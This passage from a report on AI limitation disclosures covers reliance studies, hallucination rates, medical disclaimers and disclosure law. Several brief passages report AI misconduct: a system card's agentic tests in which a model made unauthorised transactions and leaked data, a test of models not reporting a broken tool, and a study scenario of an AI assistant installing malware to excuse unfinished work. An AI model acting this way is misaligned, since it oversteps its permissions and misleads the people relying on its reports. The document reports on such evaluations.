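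An AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 if the scores follow bell curves. With a signal this good for the 100 disagreements in the hotel review example, a person who used it perfectly would get about 82 answers right, only two more than someone who always followed the AI. The benefit is larger if adopting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Never following the AI would then cause 80 units of harm, and using the signal could reduce that to about 64.

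A model could also use its confidence score to withhold doubtful answers, but this would withhold many right answers too. In an example from the 2026 paper, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the right answers, which is more than 375 of the 750 right answers in a set of 1,000. Showing the doubtful answers with a warning avoids this loss, but only if people use the warning well.

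People also cannot act on a model's uncertainty if they cannot see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of three language models with people's confidence in the models' answers. The models' confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people's confidence did. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanation matched the model's confidence, with doubtful language for doubtful answers. This supports expressing a model's uncertainty in words. But the researchers measured what people believed about the answers rather than whether they relied on them. They also applied the matching rule to ratings they had already collected, so nobody in that analysis used a system that followed the rule throughout.

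In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were about 0.25 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI stated high certainty than when it stated low certainty. They were only about 0.14 points more confident when its advice was right than when it was wrong. If a model overstates its certainty, people will probably be too confident as well.

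### More detail can reduce checking

A long answer can mix well-supported claims with guesses, so a single score for the whole answer may hide the weak part. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed signals help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a score for the whole answer, one saw a diagram that scored each step of the argument, and one saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

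Highlighted words made people agree with the AI more often. The scores for each step did not change how often people agreed, but people who saw them searched the web less and opened fewer links. They seem to have studied the AI's uncertainty instead of checking its claims. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. The questions may have been too hard for a better signal to help, and gpt-4o-mini's scores were often overconfident on wrong answers.

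Each display used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the signal's quality. The result for highlighted words should still caution designers, because such highlighting marks unlikely words, not necessarily unlikely claims, and a reader may wrongly take unmarked text as confirmed.

Behzad and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out most of the detail. Their decision tree had 517 nodes, and they decided that even one full path through it could overwhelm participants, so they showed them a single percentage instead.

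The amount of warning people need may also change as they use a system. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors accepted 26% of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. When trust was high, the researchers showed people reasons the AI might be wrong, and when trust was low, reasons it might be right. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

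This method would be hard to use in a chatbot, because it relied on participants rating their trust after every question. Estimates of trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough to show when trust was very high or very low.

### Failure patterns that are hard to describe

Some failures do not fit a category that people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns in a dataset of school mathematics problems already sorted by skill. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The researchers left out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the analysis.

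A shorter list is easier to remember, but in this case it covers fewer of the errors. If this pattern holds for newer models, targeted disclosures will become less complete as models improve, because the remaining errors will be scattered across tasks the model usually gets right. But two models and one set of school problems are too little evidence to establish a trend, and sorting the problems differently might reveal clearer patterns.

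A pattern can also be too broad. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio above 0.5 in every mathematics subject, so the only accurate warning was not to trust it with mathematics. That warning was useful to someone who also wanted help with history, but it could not help a mathematics student decide which answers to trust.

Stringham and colleagues also tested whether software could find the known failure patterns automatically. One method that asked a language model to describe the failures came close, but a method from a 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues did not. Poor descriptions may partly explain why the 2023 study found no improvement in people's accuracy after teaching them where GPT-3.5-turbo failed.

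Another reason may be that people recognised the risky questions but could not answer them without the AI. People became better at predicting when a model would be wrong after Stringham and colleagues taught them its failure patterns, but their final answers were no more accurate. A disclosure can therefore teach people where an AI fails without helping them, if they have no other way to get the answer.

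### False reassurance about everything else

A list of weaknesses may also lead people to assume that the AI is reliable at everything not on the list. Cabrera and colleagues found signs of this in the hotel review task. On the 20 ordinary items, people who saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots were about 20 percentage points more accurate than people without an AI, while those who saw only the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate than people without one. They concluded that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI where there was no warning, but they do not report a significant difference between the two groups that had an AI.

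In that experiment, relying more on the AI for ordinary items was the right response, because the AI was 95% accurate on them. The descriptions covered seven of its eight errors. Few real disclosures could be so complete. A list that covered only 11% of a model's errors, like the single weak skill for GPT-4o, would leave most of the errors in the tasks where people now trusted the model more.

The experiment on medical questions gives some evidence against false reassurance. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time and those in the impersonal group 33%, compared with 33% for people who never saw any doubt. If people had taken the absence of doubt as a sign that an answer was right, the first two groups should have accepted more of these wrong answers than the third. However, Kim and colleagues used only eight questions, and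 people had no way to learn over time whether answers without expressed doubt were usually right.

The evidence is stronger that explicit signs of reliability, such as the high confidence scores in the income experiment, mislead people. None of these studies tested whether an ordinary help page listing an AI's weak tasks makes people careless about its other tasks. Blanchard and colleagues also found that none of the 18 studies they reviewed compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment, so researchers do not yet know whether people check an answer more carefully because its subject is on a list.

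## When people lose confidence in an AI system, does the doubt spread, and what do they use instead?

Developers write limitation disclosures to make people doubt particular outputs, but people may also start to doubt other outputs and other AI systems. After the FDA warned about antidepressants for young people, doctors also treated fewer adults for depression. Similarly, a student who learns that ChatGPT invents citations may start to doubt its real citations, its grammar corrections, or other companies' chatbots. Whether this harms the student depends on what the student uses instead.

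### From wrong outputs to right ones

The clearest evidence that general warnings lower belief in true statements comes from research on news. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) showed Americans true and false headlines. A general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both the false headlines and the true ones. Tags on particular headlines, such as "Rated false", did not change how people judged untagged headlines.

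Labelling a text as AI-generated has a similar effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether an AI or a person had written them. This effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

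Neither team measured reliance, because people only rated the headlines or said whether they would share them. In studies that measured reliance on AI advice, the doubt sometimes spread to good advice and sometimes didn't. For example, people who saw the disclaimer tested by Bo and colleagues were slightly less likely to follow good advice about bean jars, but not about law questions. All these results come from short online experiments.

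### From one task to another

People may ask a chatbot to correct an essay and plan a holiday in the same conversation, although it may be much better at one than the other. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people's opinions of an AI carry over from one task to another. In the study, 240 people used a scripted AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Each person did ten rounds of each task, estimated the AI's accuracy along the way, and chose in every round whether to accept its output or work alone.

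People's opinions of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. For each 10 points higher someone's final estimate of the AI's accuracy was in one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task affected the new estimate only through the impression it had left.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how far doubt might spread after a disclosure. Suppose a notice about false citations lowers a student's estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy by 20 points. If the notice has the same effect as direct experience, the student will start the next task with an estimate 6 to 8 points lower. According to the experiment's model of how estimates affect choices, someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's outputs would then accept about 47%, a small drop. But nobody in the experiment read a disclosure, so the assumption that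 it works like direct experience is untested.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict because a system's failure on one task sometimes signals a wider weakness. A chatbot that invents book titles may well invent court cases too. Carry-over is a mistake when people ignore good evidence that the abilities differ, and there is some sign that people do this. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

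Some failures may create more doubt than others. In laboratory experiments by the economists Raux and Dreyfuss, people concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy, and from its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A person who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word might therefore expect it to be bad at summarising a contract, although the two abilities have little to do with each other. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), also describes a field experiment in which people judged a parenting-advice AI by how closely its answers resembled those a person might give.

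In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether failures on easy tasks also reduce use. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams and planted one, three or five errors in either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

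Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But in a questionnaire, people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more after errors on easy diagrams (p = 0.036). These errors seem to have affected opinions more than behaviour. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. They bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis.

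All the tasks involved diagrams, so the experiment does not show whether failures at drawing make people less willing to use the same AI for writing. Biswas and colleagues' evidence is more relevant, but it comes from a single session with a scripted AI.

### From one system to others

If one company admits that its AI makes mistakes, people may doubt other companies' AI too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care hours the state had suddenly cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated how likely the algorithm or employee doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the employee. In another experiment,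 participants with a background in technology showed a similar gap.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to see algorithms as more alike than humans, which leads them to infer more about other algorithms from one algorithm's failure than about other people from one person's. To test this, they told some participants that each state used different contractors and that the algorithms had very little in common. The expected failure rating was then 4.6 for another algorithm and 4.5 for another person, and the difference was no longer significant. Doubt also did not spread when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

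Every participant in these comparisons read about a failure, so the ratings show that people generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not how much the article changed anyone's opinion of other algorithms. The experiments also concerned government benefits, where most people have no choice of system. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm were less willing to apply for benefits if their own state used an algorithm. Someone who needs the money but does not apply may have no other source of support.

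Deliberate wrongdoing by one AI system can damage the reputation of AI systems as a group, as mistakes can. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked people to read about an office assistant who deliberately installed malicious software to excuse unfinished work. When the assistant was a chatbot, people thought worse of chatbot assistants in general, and when it was human, they thought worse of human assistants to a similar degree. In a second experiment, which asked about AIs and humans in general, one AI's behaviour affected people's view of all AIs, but one human's behaviour did not affect their view of all humans.

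Both teams measured opinions or intentions. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues that comes closer to measuring reliance. In that experiment, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. All this evidence comes from scenarios and laboratory tasks, and none of these researchers tracked whether bad news about one AI product reduced real customers' use of another.

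### Do people go back to their own judgement?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a less accurate human. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who asked people to make forecasts such as how well MBA students would do. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were more likely to choose the less accurate human.

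Later research partly supports this result. According to Longoni and colleagues, people in the 2015 experiments had no clear preference when they did not know how well the model or the human performed. Other teams have also found that bad advice reduces people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a person. But Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) did not find this larger drop when the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people making numerical estimates prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, so people are not averse to algorithms in general.

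The two experiments from 2026 found a weaker reaction to errors than the phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests. In the diagram experiment, someone interested only in average earnings should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. Each average bid therefore implies an estimate of that chance:

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
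|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

The success rate people saw fell by 40 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. People used the tool less after more errors, but their reaction was small for the evidence they had. They also bid low after just one error, perhaps because they would have to write their own instructions for the tool or because they disliked the risk of losing money. The last column is therefore not an exact measure of what they believed.

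Biswas and colleagues found the same caution in a different task. After each success or failure, people changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by only about half as much as probability theory requires. If people adjust this little to errors they see for themselves, a single sentence about errors may have little effect. Neither team compared the AI with a human adviser who made the same mistakes, so neither tested Dietvorst and colleagues' idea that people forgive humans more easily.

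People's confidence in themselves also affects whether they return to their own judgement. Among participants who gave the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, the more confident ones were less likely to accept its output. A disclosure can therefore lead people to rely on their own answer because they feel sure of it, even if that confidence is unjustified.

People also avoid algorithms for reasons that have little to do with errors. A summary from The Living Library lists reasons such as a desire for control and a belief that human experts have knowledge no algorithm could use. More accurate information about an AI's failures would probably not persuade someone who rejects the AI for these reasons.

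### What is the alternative worth?

As with drugs, relying too little on an AI system does harm only when people use something worse in its place. A student who stops asking ChatGPT for book titles and searches a library catalogue will find real books, and may be better off. If the student writes down half-remembered titles instead of searching, the bibliography may get worse.

An AI's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what people lose when they stop using it. Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios from a set of ten and say what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and others used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants using the models named one in fewer than 35% of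 cases. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this was no better than the result for participants who used their usual resources.

The experiment suggests that a patient who gave up the chatbot would, on average, have lost nothing, at least on these scenarios and with these models, which are now well behind the best. Judged only by the models' own scores, the chatbot would seem a nearly perfect adviser, but users' final answers did not reflect the models' knowledge, perhaps because people left out symptoms or did not recognise the right suggestion among several. If newer systems ask better questions, patients will lose more by abandoning them, even if the systems' medical knowledge stays the same.

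Doctors have better alternatives to AI than most patients do, but they can still do worse by ignoring good advice. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists predictions from an AI that reads chest X-rays. The predictions did not reliably improve the radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own reading. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors rejected correct diagnoses more often when their trust was low. A warning that lowered trust further could therefore lead to more mistakes, although a specialist's own judgement would still catch many of them.

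Ignoring an AI can also help, as in the older book review test, where people working alone did better than the AI. But these comparisons all come from controlled tasks where the researchers chose the alternative, and in most of them people who rejected the AI's advice could only use their own answer. None of the experiments followed people afterwards to see whether they asked a friend, paid a professional, searched the web or gave up. This is a large gap compared with drug research, where prescription records at least show which other medicines people took.

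### Switching to a rival AI

People who lose confidence in one chatbot can also switch to another. If a careful developer publishes a long list of weaknesses and a rival publishes almost nothing, some users will probably take the rival's silence as a sign of reliability. Some Scottish doctors similarly moved dementia patients to haloperidol, which the 2004 warning letter had not named.

Only indirect evidence suggests that disclosures push people towards rivals that disclose less. In the experiment with Copilot in Bing, people who saw first-person expressions of doubt were less willing to use the system again, but they had no competing product to choose. If doubt spreads from one AI to all of them, as Longoni and colleagues' results suggest, fewer people will switch to a rival AI, whether it is better or worse than the one they doubt.

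Products can differ greatly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, give a partial answer or admit that it does not know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these cases in which it gives a wrong answer. A model with a low rate therefore often makes its own case-level disclosure when it lacks the answer.

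In October 2026 the rate at which a model guesses when it lacks the answer was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis (2026) found 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra therefore guesses about five times as often as Carbon when it lacks the answer, so someone who switches between the two will get a model that guesses far more or far less often, depending on the direction of the switch.

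The rate alone does not show which model gives more wrong answers overall, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results per 1,000 questions:

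| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 |

A person who switches from Opus to Carbon would avoid about 130 wrong answers but lose about 65 right ones. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true for someone checking a drug dose, but perhaps not for someone collecting quiz ideas who will look up every answer.

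These results come from tests of factual recall, not records of what happens to users. They are weak evidence of which model writes safer code or gives better advice, and a chatbot that searches the web may make different errors. The best alternative may also be unavailable. When Artificial Analysis published its October results, Google had released the two Gemini models only to selected users.

Even people who stay with the same company may find that the product has changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was higher, at 59%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis had removed easier questions from the test in October. By then, a user who left because of the older model's guessing could have been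 avoiding a problem that OpenAI had substantially reduced.

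## What do AI developers disclose today, and what does the law require?

Most AI developers show chatbot users a general disclaimer and describe a model's specific failures in help pages and technical reports. The law does little to change this for ordinary chatbots. Europe's strictest disclosure rules do not apply until December 2027, and New York's governor vetoed a bill in November 2026 that would have required a general disclaimer.

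### What users see on the screen

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a permanent footnote much like ChatGPT's. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes it as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company X, has a warning in its terms of service but none on the screen where people type, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

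ChatGPT's notice used to look more specific. In May 2023 it read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" (Willison, 2023). That list covers nearly everything a person might ask about, so users lost little when OpenAI dropped it, and the current wording at least tells them to check. Willison thought the 2023 notice inadequate because it didn't mention a worse problem, that ChatGPT would invent new details to defend a false claim.

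Help pages contain more specific disclosures. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can be wrong about people and about how Gemini itself works, such as how it was trained. Google also tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. These are subjects where errors can do serious harm, but not necessarily the ones where Gemini makes the most errors. Anthropic similarly asks users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice from Claude.

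Case-level disclosures are less common. In 2024 Google described a button that compares Gemini's statements with search results and highlights each statement in green if the results seem to agree with it and in orange if they seem to differ.

| Disclosure | Kind | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" | General | Everyone who uses the chat screen |
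| "Gemini can misrepresent how it works" | Targeted | People who open the help page |
| Orange highlight on one statement | Case-level | People who press the button |

### System cards and guidance for businesses

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, mainly about its safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of factual accuracy on old conversations in which users had flagged an error. It reports whether Astra's new answers contain any error and whether they repeat the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. Readers also cannot learn from either measure which subjects to be careful with.

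The card is more specific about what Astra does when it operates a computer for someone. OpenAI ran deliberately difficult workplace tests in which Astra had instructions to ask for approval before important actions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and leaked data in 4.5%, but took no destructive actions, such as deleting files. These rates don't measure how often Astra makes such errors in everyday use, but a company could reasonably conclude from them that it should supervise payments and data sharing most closely.

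OpenAI also tests whether its models report limitations themselves. In one test, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool does not work. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. A model that reports the problem makes a case-level disclosure that reaches people who would never open a system card.

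Useful information can also appear outside a model card's limitations section. Under "Known Limitations" in the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and heavy use of computing resources, then refers readers to the previous model's card for more. A separate table of test results shows that violations of Google's safety policies in an automated multilingual test rose by 5.4 percentage points from the previous model. Google DeepMind describes the change as slight and found that nearly all the flagged responses it reviewed were false alarms or not serious. Even so, a business with customers who do not speak English would want to know about the increase.

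Length is another obstacle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Few people who use Claude to draft a letter will read it, though researchers, journalists and large customers may.

Guidance for workplaces is shorter and sometimes more practical. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises employees to turn on web search when they need recent information and to open the links that ChatGPT cites. Google Cloud warns business customers that Gemini may be overconfident in unusual situations and may misunderstand physical properties. If one of those businesses builds a chatbot for its own customers, those customers will see only the warnings the business decides to pass on.

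### Medical disclaimers have become rare

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models say they are not qualified to give medical advice. In early 2025 the researchers asked 17 language models 500 common patient questions, three times each. They counted explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but not suggestions to see a doctor.

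| Year of the models | Models tested | Average share of answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was less steady than these averages suggest. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Without that model, the average for that year would be a little over 1%, so most developers had already almost stopped including disclaimers by then. Of the 2025 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

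Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o added disclaimers to 11.7% of its mammogram answers, the August version to 1.7%, and the November version to none. The paper's overall rate of 1.05% for images in 2025 is probably too low, because a simple average of the published rates for the four 2025 models is about 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

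Disclaimers did not always appear where an error would be most dangerous. Across all the models, 12.6% of answers about mental health included one, compared with only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions. The pattern was better for images, where models gave more disclaimers for signs of cancer or pneumonia than for healthy scans. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have removed disclaimers as performance improved, or newer models may simply be both more accurate and less cautious in their wording.

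Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. They did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do, and the evidence that general disclaimers help is weak. They also used the models through a developer interface, so they did not count any notices that the consumer apps display.

All these models are now old, so the results do not show how often today's models give medical disclaimers. OpenAI, at least, still regards fewer caveats as progress. Its Astra card lists being less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" among the model's improvements. Removing uninformative caveats may be an improvement, but training a model to give fewer caveats could also remove useful ones.

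### What the law requires

The main legal rules differ in how much detail they require and whether they apply yet:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Must anyone measure the effect on reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from the same dates | A design that lets people understand, supervise and override the system | No |
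| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | Notice that the user is dealing with an AI, and marking of AI-generated content | No |
| FDA rules for medical devices | In force | Instructions, hazards and precautions; FDA draft guidance on AI also recommends performance by group | Not directly |
| New York bill A3411 | Vetoed | General notice that output may be inaccurate | No |

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 13, the developer must give the employer instructions that state how accurate the software is and which known circumstances could make it dangerous or unfair. This disclosure is targeted, but it goes to the employer, not the applicants. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency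 to overrely on it, but it does not require anyone to run an experiment to check whether they do.

EU legislators postponed both articles this summer in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The articles will apply to most high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

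The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also lists this deadline. Neither duty requires developers to disclose a system's limitations, so a user can know that an answer came from an AI without learning that it might be wrong.

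In the United States, the rules for medical AI depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from this category. Among other conditions, the professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation and must not have to rely primarily on it. Reliance is therefore part of the legal test, but the test concerns what the developer intends rather than how doctors behave.

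If the software is a medical device, its labelling must cover hazards and precautions. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that labels for AI devices also describe known limitations and performance in different groups of patients. For some devices, the agency also expects tests of whether people can use the product safely, which is the closest any of these rules comes to measuring a disclosure's effect. But these tests are designed to find mistakes in operating the device, and they need not compare how often doctors follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

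Microsoft's design guidance page *Hugging Chat*, which uses a general disclaimer from 2024 as its example, goes further than the law. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users.

### New York's vetoed notice

New York nearly required a general disclaimer by law. Two state legislators introduced the bill after Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues in 2024. The final version, which the legislature passed in March 2026, would have required a clear and conspicuous notice that a generative AI system's output "may be inaccurate". A lawyer told Pluribus News (*N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement*) that the law would probably have been the first of its kind in the country.

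In CCIA's *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026), a technology trade association asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that people ignore warnings they see too often, and that a voice assistant might have to speak the warning before every answer. It also objected to penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, because the bill did not make clear whether a violation meant a whole session or a single answer. Its complaint that the word "inappropriate" was vague was out of date, since the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) shows that word in the original text but not in the summary of the final bill.

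Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November. Campbell reports that Hochul considered it too broad, since it would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and thought it might violate free-speech protections. Clyde Vanel, the bill's Assembly sponsor, hopes to negotiate a compromise next year. The veto changes nothing for ChatGPT users, who already see such a notice, but it means xAI does not have to add one to Grok's chat screen.

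### Disclosure as protection from lawsuits

Developers also write disclosures to limit their legal liability. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk" and must check its accuracy before using or sharing it. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. These terms do not cover users in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and elsewhere they apply only as far as local law allows.

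A company cannot always avoid responsibility by publishing correct information elsewhere. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and pointed to the correct policy elsewhere on its website. Blanchard and colleagues explain that the Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible. The case does not settle how much a clear warning beside the chatbot's answer would have helped Air Canada, and the small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

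Professionals who use AI also remain responsible for its errors. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that AI invented, which judges treat as the lawyer's failure to check rather than an excusable fault in the tool. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations.

A disclaimer may protect a company even less if its other statements give a different impression. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The courts have not decided the claims, but a disclaimer about mistakes would not obviously rebut the claim of deception.

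Fear of lawsuits probably encourages developers to word their warnings broadly. If OpenAI listed three subjects in which ChatGPT often fails, someone harmed by an error in a fourth could argue that the list was misleading. A detailed list would also be evidence that the company knew about a problem before it hurt anyone. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies to every error without identifying a specific one. Telling users not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice may also help a developer argue that the chatbot is not a medical device, since that classification depends partly on the developer's intended use for it.

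This is an inference from the companies' incentives, because they do not publish why they choose a particular wording. They also have an incentive to be specific. Under US product liability law, a company that knows of a specific danger can lose a case because its warning was too general to help anyone avoid it.

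## How should an AI limitation disclosure be written, released and tested?

The best-supported advice for developers is to name the task the AI fails at and tell people what to do instead. Much of the evidence comes from drug warnings, so its value depends on how closely AI disclosures resemble them.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Five differences affect the risk of collapse, spillover and neglect, which here means carrying on as if there were no warning.

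Patients usually receive a drug warning through a prescriber, whereas most chatbot users read a notice alone. Neglect is therefore more likely, because users have no professional duty to act on what they read. Collapse is also more likely for the individual, because no expert tells them when a warning does not apply. Spillover to other people is probably smaller, because a wary ChatGPT user changes only their own habits, whereas a family doctor who becomes wary of antidepressants changes the treatment of many patients. An exception is an employer who becomes wary and bans the tool for all staff.

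An AI notice may also appear at every use. The closest medical equivalent is the alert a doctor sees when prescribing two drugs that interact. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Most overrides were probably sensible, because pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Constant notices make a collapse in reliance less likely, but they make users much more likely to ignore the notices, which is reasonable when most of them do not matter.

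Biswas and colleagues point out that users can check many AI outputs immediately, for instance by running a piece of code. This makes collapse and spillover less likely, because someone who doubts the AI after a warning soon finds that most of its answers are right. But this depends on people learning which answers were right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 study in which 418 people in the UK saw 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer, without being told which were correct. Their trust did not match the AI's accuracy any better with experience. Some participants had read beforehand that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the prediction a lot, but this disclosure had only small and inconsistent effects.

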